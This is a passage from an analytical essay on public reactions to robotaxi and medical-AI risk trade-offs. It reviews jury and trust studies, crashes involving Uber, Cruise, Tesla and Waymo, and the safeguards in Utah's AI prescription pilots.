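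Viscusi's participants also answered alone, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what a real jury would award. Judges might react less strongly, since Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges were less inclined than jury-eligible citizens to demand zero risk.

### Taboo trade-offs

The carmakers in these cases weighed lives against money. People may judge a robotaxi company differently if it compares 60 deaths with 100, because both sides of that comparison are lives.

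The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "taboo trade-off" for weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money, and "tragic trade-off" for choosing between two sacred things. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, they thought better of him for agonizing over the decision.

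By this account, people should receive Mawakana's argument better than they did Ford's, as long as they believe she is comparing deaths with deaths. Witherite didn't believe it, and said that financial incentives and speed to market had overtaken safety at Waymo. A robotaxi company does make money from its cars, and it constantly has to decide how much of that money to spend on making them safer. Suppose that $50 million of better sensors would cut the deaths in case A from 60 to 50. The 40 lives the company already saves justify replacing human drivers, but not leaving out the sensors. To defend leaving them out, the company would have to put a dollar value on ten lives, as Ford did.

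Cass Sunstein offered another explanation of Viscusi's results in *Moral Heuristics* (2005), suggesting that people follow a rule of thumb against knowingly causing a human death. A company that calculates how many people will die makes its knowledge obvious in a way that a company vaguely aware of "a risk" does not. Sunstein thought the rule was generally sound but worked badly in some cases.

The rule works badly for anyone who operates on a large scale. If each robotaxi trip has a 1 in 50 million chance of killing someone, a company that runs 100 million trips a year knows to expect two deaths. A man who drives himself home at ten times that risk can honestly say he didn't expect to kill anybody. Taken literally, the rule would also make it wrong for a government to let people drive, since officials know roughly how many drivers will kill someone. Few people think it is wrong, perhaps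 because each of those drivers expected to get home safely.

Still, knowledge should affect blame in some cases. Ford's managers knew about a particular fault and how to repair it cheaply, whereas a company that has fixed every fault it can find knows only that it can still expect two deaths a year.

### Sacrificing people and counting everyone equally

In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), by Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, reports five studies of how people see those who answer such dilemmas. Participants generally thought that people who refused to sacrifice someone were more moral and trustworthy than people who were willing to. Participants also trusted those who refused with more money in games where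 the recipient could keep it all.

This distrust is understandable, because someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save more people might do the same to you. But utilitarians, who want to produce the greatest total well-being, also believe in giving equal weight to everyone's interests, including strangers'. Everett and three colleagues tested reactions to the two ideas separately in *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), with 2,086 participants. People who supported sacrificing someone were less popular for a range of social roles. Those who supported helping strangers as much as their own family were less popular as friends or spouses, but not as political leaders.

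During the Covid pandemic, Everett and colleagues ran a similar experiment with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries. Some read about leaders who would sacrifice some patients to save more, for instance by taking ventilators from older people to give to younger ones. Others read about leaders who would send medicine wherever it did the most good, even abroad. People trusted leaders less for supporting the sacrifice of patients and more for supporting sending medicine where it did the most good. This showed both in what people said and in whom they chose to manage a charitable donation.

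Deploying robotaxis in case A seems closer to the second kind of policy. The city gives equal weight to the people robotaxis would kill and the people human drivers would kill, and it doesn't use anyone's death to save others. "Society will accept a death" sounds much more like sacrificing somebody. Mawakana might have had a warmer reception if she had said that a death on the road matters equally whoever is driving. The pandemic experiment is only indirect evidence for this, though, because it didn't involve cars or companies.

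An American dispute over clean air fits the same pattern. Regulators routinely publish the value they put on preventing a death, and few people notice. But when the Environmental Protection Agency tried an analysis that valued older people's lives 37 percent lower than other people's, there was a public outcry over the unequal values, and the agency dropped the idea.

People may be especially suspicious of a machine that weighs lives. Simon Myers and Everett (2025) ran four experiments on AI moral advisers with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when they reasoned in a utilitarian way. They also expected an AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

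A robotaxi company may therefore face suspicion before it says anything. If people already imagine that its software decides whom to hit, an executive who talks about acceptable deaths will seem to confirm that belief. The company would do well to explain that comparing annual death tolls is different from programming a car to run over one person to save two.

### Whether distrust counts against the calculation

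If robotaxis would cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60, disliking the person who says so doesn't change either number. People distrust that person because of what he or she might do next or might have left out.

Distrust of an executive who seems comfortable with deaths can still be a good reason to check the calculation. Such an executive might also be comfortable with skipping an expensive repair, and the public can't see most of what a company decides. The sensible response is for someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the calculation, and for a public body to decide what to do about it. If the city refused to calculate, the same deaths would occur and it would know less about how to prevent them.

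Distrust can also cause deaths by keeping people out of safer cars, so companies have a reason to choose their words carefully but are also tempted to say nothing.

### Whether companies hide their estimates

Viscusi believes American carmakers have given in to the temptation to avoid safety analyses. In the 1970s and 1980s, the large companies wrote detailed analyses of what safety features would cost and how many lives they would save, and plaintiffs' lawyers later read them to juries. Viscusi found no recent analyses of this kind. In 2014, regulators fined General Motors $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch. The 315-page report from the company's own investigation mentioned no safety study of the switch. GM had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". Its managers used the term "the GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to do something that nobody intended to do.

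An honest analysis would probably have supported a recall. GM expected a recall to cost about $100 million. At $9.1 million per death prevented, avoiding the 13 deaths it first acknowledged would have been worth $118 million. The company later linked 124 deaths to the switch.

Viscusi's explanation is plausible, but his evidence is circumstantial. He didn't quote anyone at GM saying that the verdicts had ended the analyses. A company that doesn't want to report a defect has other reasons to keep the word "defect" out of its files. An outsider would also find just as little if companies were still doing the analyses but hiding them better.

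He proposed a legal safe harbor for companies that analyze safety features using federal methods and the federal value of a life. If the analysis showed that a feature was not worth its cost, the company could present it in court, but the victim's lawyers could not bring it up first. This would make it safer for companies to put such analyses in writing, but it would also let them decide whether the jury saw them. A regulator could get some of the same benefit without that drawback by requiring every robotaxi company to file an estimate of expected deaths before deployment, so that no jury could treat having one as a sign of callousness.

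### Whether candor helps

Viscusi's last version is slight evidence that explaining an analysis helps a company. When participants learned that similar studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, fewer wanted to punish the company, and the median award fell to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

Vaccines are a closer parallel, because health officials also have to tell people that something that protects most of them may hurt a few. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a Covid vaccine. Some read vague reassurance, while others read an open description of its drawbacks. The open description made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. A robotaxi company that is frank about deaths might similarly lose some riders now but have more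 credibility when a crash happens.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, although hospital lawyers had feared that disclosure would bring more of them. There was no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may explain only part of the drop.

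Whether candor saves lives overall depends on how many riders it puts off and how likely a company is to get caught hiding something. In case A, robotaxis save 40 lives a year. Suppose that being frank about deaths drives away a tenth of riders, so that four fewer lives are saved each year, or 20 over five years. Hiding the estimate of deaths keeps those riders, but if it comes out, the city suspends the service for two years and 80 lives are lost. Hiding the estimate therefore loses more lives on average than disclosing it if the chance of exposure is above one in four. The chance is probably much higher after a fatal crash, when lawyers can demand a company's internal documents.

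## What has happened after real deaths and injuries

Companies that run automated cars have already had to answer for deaths and injuries. Their experience can help test the common predictions that one death will set the technology back for years and that people react more strongly to a cover-up or an avoidable fault than to the number of people hurt.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it calculated that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking to prevent erratic stops. The car was traveling at about 43 miles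 an hour. By a rough calculation, full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed to around 10 miles an hour.

Uber relied on the safety driver to brake, but the system gave her no warning, according to KQED. Video showed her looking down just before the crash. She began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

The company stopped its road tests in every city, hired a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board as an adviser and reportedly settled with Herzberg's family. It didn't cite its overall record in its defense. That record would have done little to help, because its cars had driven only a few million miles, while Americans drove about 86 million miles for every road death.

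The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone. In 2019 it voted 3 to 0 that the probable cause of the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not put safety first. Automotive Fleet's *'Inadequate Safety Culture' to Blame for Uber's Automated Vehicle Crash* (2019) listed other factors the board thought had contributed, including Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own impairment and decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

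Within days of the crash, Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light in downtown San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise later explained that the car moved because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The woman survived with serious injuries.

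The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, and Cruise called its own car's collision with the pedestrian unavoidable. Dragging her afterward is harder to excuse, because a human driver who had just hit someone would probably not have driven on.

In January 2024, Cruise gave California's utilities commission a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told officials after one of its cars hit and dragged a woman (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, though its chief legal officer did not. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Reporters saw a video that ended just before the car hit the woman. The company's first two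 written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging.

Cruise cited its overall record, saying that none of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles before this incident, but that did not help much. On October 24, California's motor vehicle department, which had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended the company's driverless permit. Cruise then stopped driverless rides in every city, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

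Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish deliberate deception. That finding does not clear Cruise, since the firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and its lawyers had not interviewed any regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, citing its cost and growing competition.

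### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash that killed Benavides and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

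The two sides also disagreed about what Tesla had disclosed. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have key data from the crash, but a specialist they hired recovered the data from the car's own computer. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose.

After the verdict, Tesla said that the jury's decision would set back car safety and endanger the industry's work on life-saving technology. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia similarly warned the appeals court that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported. This seems exaggerated for a company of Tesla's size. The whole award was roughly one day of its 2025 revenue, though it might ruin a small company. Tesla could also have reduced the risk of having to pay by making sure that drivers watched the road.

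The attorneys general asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they said Florida law required. If the limit were based on the $43 million Tesla owed for its one-third share of the victims' losses, punitive damages would fall to $129 million, for a total of $172 million. Three times the full losses would be about $390 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages awarded. The appeal was still pending when they filed their brief. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems had stalled in committee in March.

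### Waymo's cat, school buses and power failure

In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular cat who lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Security video that emerged later appeared to show him near the stopped car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside it and tried to coax him out. A human driver might have noticed her and waited. Neighbors built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for voters in each county to decide whether to allow driverless cars.

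In 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog. According to Fortune (2023), Waymo reconstructed the crash in a simulation, compared its software with a model of a driver who is always attentive and never tired, and concluded that the car could not have avoided the dog. The method is sensible, but Waymo built the model and evaluated its own car.

Waymo's cars also kept illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. Nobody was hurt. Hoodline (2026) reported that an Austin police lieutenant called one pass "surprising for a system that's supposed to be significantly safer than humans". Waymo recalled the software in December. Its safety chief cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but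 said its cars should perform better around buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

The San Francisco power failure that December didn't hurt anyone either, but it did create a hazard. Stopping to request help from remote staff is a sensible precaution for one car, but many cars did it at the same time. Slotkin noted that a city supervisor called for a hearing, and Waymo paused its service and promised a software update.

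A more worrying case came to light in Dallas in June 2026. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes police video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. The video doesn't show that the delay caused any deaths.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles, according to the NTSB. The car braked and hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the curb, and a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911. Her injuries were minor. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reported that Waymo told federal regulators about the crash the same day.

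Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the girl. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

But the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have approached at 17 miles an hour. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might already have been driving more slowly. Federal investigators set out to examine whether the Waymo had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Koopman distinguishes between forced errors, which a driver could not reasonably have avoided, and unforced ones. Whether this crash was forced depends on whether one judges the car's driving from the moment the girl appeared or from when the car turned onto the street.

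### The deaths in Dallas and Vallejo

On August 4, 2026, Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone. Three days later, an SUV traveling about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit a man crossing a street outside a crosswalk. The impact threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane, where he struck the left rear of an empty Waymo. He later died in a hospital.

Waymo said that the SUV hit the man, who then hit the robotaxi. It said the robotaxi had been traveling at 24 miles an hour, had detected him from about 150 feet away and had slowed to about 5 miles an hour by the time he hit it. Nobody has publicly established whether the second impact contributed to his death. According to Alvarez, Dallas police said that neither the driver nor the robotaxi was at fault, but Reyes Law cautioned that the published accounts were not a final decision on fault.

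As in the Cruise crash, another vehicle threw a pedestrian toward a robotaxi. Alvarez cited Brad Templeton, a veteran of the self-driving industry, who thought Cruise's handling of the aftermath had contributed to the company's closure. Waymo published its car's speed and braking within days, and there were no reports of a suspension.

At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 in Vallejo on foot. The driver told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reported that police reviewed the car's dashcam video, which showed the car braking and steering left before it hit the man at 70 miles an hour. At least one other vehicle then hit him and drove on.

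The evidence that the car was in self-driving mode is the driver's statement. The police account doesn't make clear whether he or the software braked, and it is also unclear which impact killed the man. Police did not cite the driver at the scene, although prosecutors could still bring charges.

Early accounts of such crashes can be misleading. After a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would be wrong to count this death as caused by Autopilot, but also wrong to treat every override as proof that the system's design was not at fault.

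### Whether one death sets the technology back for years

Herzberg's death set back Uber's self-driving program. The company waited nine months before it resumed testing on public roads, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora. Uber was also losing a lot of money, especially after the pandemic reduced demand for rides, so it might have sold the division anyway.

The rest of the industry recovered faster. In December 2018, less than nine months after the crash, Waymo started a paid robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe. It kept safety drivers in the cars at first, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

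The crash that killed Herzberg may have hurt self-driving cars more in politics than in business. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the cars in 2017, but the Senate's version died at the end of 2018. Several senators had objected to it before the crash, so the crash was probably not the only reason. AAA's surveys found that more Americans were afraid of the cars after the crash, but companies still expanded in states that welcomed them.

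Cruise's crash affected other companies even less. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating on the same streets, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles. These cases count against the idea that one bad crash will halt the whole industry, but they suggest that it can put a company out of business, at least one that is already losing money.

### Concealment, avoidable faults and the number of victims

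Comparing the incidents shows how little the number of victims explains.

| | People harmed | Could the car have avoided the harm or violation? | Dispute over disclosure? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | One killed | Probably, with emergency braking on | No major dispute | Arizona ban and a nine-month halt |
| Cruise, San Francisco | One seriously injured | The dragging, yes | Yes | Loss of permit, fines and eventual closure |
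| Tesla, Benavides | One killed, one badly injured | Partly Tesla's fault, according to the jury | Yes | $243 million verdict, under appeal |
| Waymo, school buses | None | Yes | No major dispute | Recall and federal investigations |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | One with minor injuries | Disputed | No major dispute | Federal investigations |
| Waymo, Dallas | One killed | Apparently not | No major dispute | No reported suspension |

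Cruise lost its permit after a crash in which nobody died. Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions by August 2026, and the company kept expanding. Westword said none of the three was considered the cars' fault. Waymo's school-bus violations led to a recall, although no child had been hurt. Regulators had good reason to act before somebody was hurt, because every car in the fleet ran the same software.

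Cruise's suspension fits the prediction that concealment and avoidable faults matter more than the number of people harmed, but it doesn't show how much each matters. California's motor vehicle department said it suspended Cruise both because the company had misrepresented safety information and because its cars were not safe for the public. In August 2023, before the crash, the department had already told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a series of incidents, including a collision with a fire truck. If Cruise had described the dragging at once, it might still have lost its permit for a while, but it would probably have found it easier to get the permit back.

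Tesla fits the prediction least well. By April 2024 federal investigators had linked drivers' misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, a clear pattern, yet regulators never ordered Tesla to stop offering it. They relied on a recall of about two million cars to make the system better at keeping drivers attentive. Barmann reported that in October 2025 the road safety agency began investigating Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of problems such as running red lights and veering into oncoming lanes, but customers could keep using that too. This is likely because a Tesla has a human driver who can take much of the blame, as McGee did. When nobody is in the car, the company has to answer for everything the car does.

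These cases can't settle the question, because they are the ones that became famous. If a company hid a fault successfully, it would not be in the table, so famous cases probably exaggerate how often concealment backfires. Crashes that a company disclosed promptly and people then forgot are also missing. The companies also differed in size, money and the states where they operated. In a better test, researchers would collect every serious crash from the federal reports and, without knowing what regulators did next, rate how avoidable it was and how openly the company had described it. They would then check which ratings predicted a suspension. There are so few serious robotaxi crashes that a clear answer might take some years.

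### How fear of a backlash can justify caution

Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved may still want to deploy robotaxis more slowly, because a crash could frighten a city into banning them, and people would then die in crashes that robotaxis would have prevented. Kalra worried about this, and Koopman has described how it might happen. He thinks a picture of a child on a sled, hit in a crosswalk by a robotaxi that nobody had trained for sleds, would outweigh any statistics.

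The strength of the argument depends on how long the ban would last. In case A, robotaxis save 40 lives a year, so a city that spends six more months checking them loses 20. Suppose that a scandal would keep all robotaxis off the road for three years, at a cost of 120 lives. The extra checks then save lives overall if they reduce the chance of such a scandal by more than one in six. But if only the offending company has to leave, and a competitor takes over its passengers within six months, the scandal costs just 20 lives. The checks could then at best break even, and only by turning a certain scandal into an impossible one. (Both calculations leave out any crashes that the checks would prevent.)

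Events in San Francisco after the Cruise incident looked more like the second possibility than the first. The backlash argument is therefore a weaker reason to delay every company's cars than it seemed in 2017, when Kalra made it, but it is still a strong reason to take precautions that don't delay them. Cruise's staff could have told regulators about the dragging in one sentence. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses in Austin while engineers worked on the fault, which would have reduced service by a few hours a day.

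The argument can also justify industry-wide rules. A careless company keeps all the profit from launching early, but its competitors also lose business if it provokes a general ban. Careful companies therefore have a selfish reason to support minimum standards.

If fear of a backlash is enough to justify delay, people can keep a safe technology off the road just by threatening to react unreasonably. An established company could also use this argument to keep out newcomers, and an executive could use it to justify hiding a crash for the public's own good. Officials who rely on the argument should have to say how likely they think a backlash is and how long it would last, as they would with any other risk.

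The spread of robotaxis since 2023 suggests that the public tolerates many problems with them. Waymo's cars had driven about 7 million miles without a human driver by the month of Cruise's crash, and nearly 40 times that by June 2026. The total kept growing through the complaints about the cat, the buses and the blackout. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 passengers in Dallas before the company opened the service there to everyone. The growth might have been faster without these incidents, and much of it reflects Waymo's ample funding and friendly state governments more than any change in public opinion.

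This growth has also not tested Mawakana's prediction that society will accept a death caused by a robotaxi. As of August 2026, no authority had blamed one of Waymo's driverless cars for killing a person. Herzberg's death is the closest precedent, but prosecutors in that case could charge a human safety driver.

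## The same argument for medical AI and chatbots

A patient who follows an AI's advice may be harmed by a mistake, but she also stands to gain and can usually say no. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may have neither benefited from it nor agreed to the risk. If people object to the net-benefit argument mainly because companies endanger bystanders, they should find it much easier to accept in medicine.

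The argument is also simpler for a single patient. If an AI reading her scans would cut her chance of dying of a missed cancer from 5 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, nobody has to weigh her life against a stranger's. The AI could miss a tumor that a human would have caught, but she would still have had good reason beforehand to want the AI to read her scans.

### How many mistakes people tolerate from medical AI

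When a Copenhagen hospital started using an AI to read knee X-rays, the AI misdiagnosed the first patient. The mistake wasn't dangerous, but it made the research team sceptical enough to ask their colleagues what error rate they would accept from such a system. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that 45 people in the radiology department, including secretaries, answered an anonymous poll at a morning meeting. On average, they would accept mistakes in 11.3 percent of cases from human readers and 6.8 percent from AI.

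Those averages leave out one respondent, who would have accepted 30 percent from humans and 80 percent from AI. Including that answer changes the averages to 11.7 and 8.4 percent, and the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant. The respondents were also hospital staff who knew the technology, not patients.

Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on this task 10 to 14 percent of the time, and that this AI did so 13 percent of the time. The staff therefore tolerated about as many mistakes from human readers as those readers already made, but only about half as many from the AI as it made. In the car surveys, people demanded far more safety from human drivers than drivers have ever achieved. People who work beside radiologists probably have a better idea of how often radiologists are wrong.

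An older study, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, found that 64 percent of about 630 clinicians wanted an AI that screens for disease to beat the average specialist, and 80 percent wanted the same of an AI that advises a specialist. The stricter standard for the advisory AI makes sense even though the specialist would be there to catch mistakes, because an AI no better than she is adds little to her judgment. A screening AI that only matches the average specialist could still be valuable in a town with no specialist.

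Patients also seem to forgive people more easily than AI. In Swedish interviews reported in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI, reasoning that humans make mistakes. Two of them gave the stronger reason that an AI could make the same mistake systematically, while one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day.

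Sweden also has some of the best evidence on what those women might gain. Researchers there randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI helped the radiologists and chose which mammograms needed a second reader. According to results published in January 2026, doctors found cancers between screenings in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the ordinary screening group. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group did no worse, and its radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

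The way researchers ask the question matters here too. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, a 2026 study of people with an eye disease, used conjoint analysis, in which participants rank whole packages of features and researchers work out how much each feature counts. The error rate and whether there was a second check counted far more than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Whether the second checker was human made almost no difference. Yet several participants commented that hospitals should not use AI at all.

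Direct questions may therefore exaggerate how much patients would give up to avoid a machine. But some of the resistance is real. A December 2025 review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, describes research in which patients trusted physicians more than AI even after learning that a human was more likely to make a biased error. In two other studies it covers, patients thought that people could learn from mistakes but AI could not. They were partly right, because approved medical AI usually stays fixed, as Lenskjold and colleagues pointed out. It gives the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one, and improves only when the company replaces it.

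### Comparing AI with the care people actually get

Supporters of medical AI argue that it should be compared with whatever the patient would otherwise get, not with a good doctor who has plenty of time. The alternative may be a rushed appointment, a long wait or no care at all. Luis Wenus, who runs the health company Nolla, said in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that AI will matter most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive".

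An invented example shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose 10,000 people have run out of blood pressure pills, and 6,000 would see a doctor while 4,000 would go untreated. Serious harm occurs in 2 of every 1,000 people treated by a doctor, 4 of every 1,000 treated by an AI and 10 of every 1,000 who go untreated.

| | Harmed among the 6,000 with a doctor | Harmed among the 4,000 without | Total |
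|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Everyone uses the AI | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Only people without a doctor use the AI | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The AI is twice as dangerous as a doctor, yet the total falls even if everyone uses it. But people who switch from a doctor to the AI are worse off, much like the walkers in case B, except that they chose to switch. The AI's advantage over no care is a strong reason to offer it to people who would otherwise get none, but a poor reason to let it replace doctors. In practice, it is hard to offer it only to people without care, because a cheap, fast AI will also attract people who have a doctor. If a rural clinic lost its routine patients and closed, the people who most needed a doctor would have to travel further.

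It is also hard to know how many people would go without care if they couldn't use the AI. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, wrote in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties were short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), also said that patients could already see one of the company's doctors by video for $39. Some patients could therefore use a video call instead of the AI.

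Doctronic added that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, look for side effects and adjust the dose. The board was describing what doctors should do rather than what they often do, so the disagreement resembles the one over whether to compare self-driving cars with the average driver or a careful one.

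Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that Americans' failure to take their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year. He attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths, roughly as many as on the country's roads. But his 30 percent includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a renewal won't help them pay for it.

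The 125,000 may also be too high, since people who skip their pills differ in other ways from people who take them. In an American heart drug trial reported in 1980, about 15 percent of the men who took their placebo faithfully died within five years, compared with about 28 percent of those who often skipped it. The placebo can't have saved anyone, so the faithful takers must have been healthier or more careful to begin with.

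### How Utah weighs benefit and risk

Utah's AI office can temporarily set aside state rules to test a product. In the Doctronic pilot, which began in January 2026, the AI may renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but may not start a treatment or change a dose. A second pilot, which began in the fall, lets Nolla's AI write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Nolla's price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

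Doctronic and Nolla both have to earn more independence in stages. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, gave the numbers for Doctronic in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and ASCO AI in Oncology reported those for Nolla.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A doctor approves each renewal in advance for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves each prescription in advance for 100 patients |
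| Stage 2 | Doctors review the next 1,000 afterward | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily |
| Stage 3 | Doctors check a random sample | Doctors check a sample every week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter conditions for new prescriptions. At first, two doctors must approve each one. Before the company can move past this stage, the doctors must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that makes it turn away patients such as pregnant women. After a severe adverse event, doctors go back to approving every new prescription.

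The office writes that it starts "from what could go wrong rather than from what the product promises". It demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has kept emergencies and unstable patients out of the pilots. A regulator who cared only about the total number of lives saved might begin with those patients, since an AI could save more lives among them. Utah has chosen tasks where mistakes do little harm, so it can learn safely, but the acne pilot will provide almost no evidence on whether AI prescribing saves lives, because hardly anyone dies from untreated acne.

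About three months into the renewal pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits" and planned to collect most of that evidence in later stages.

Fierce Healthcare reported the first five months of results. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended roughly 720 renewals and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with about 655 and asked for more information about the other 65. After a second doctor reviewed those 65, about 22 remained that neither doctor had approved. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 requests it passed on. Counting a renewal as sound if either doctor approves it makes the AI look better, and the reviewers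 worked for Doctronic. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, noted that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use without a doctor. A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake, and a few hundred cases are too few to reveal a rare harm. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. Utah originally let Doctronic apply for the second stage after 250 renewals in total, barely more than one for each drug on its list. It now requires 250 in each group of medicines.

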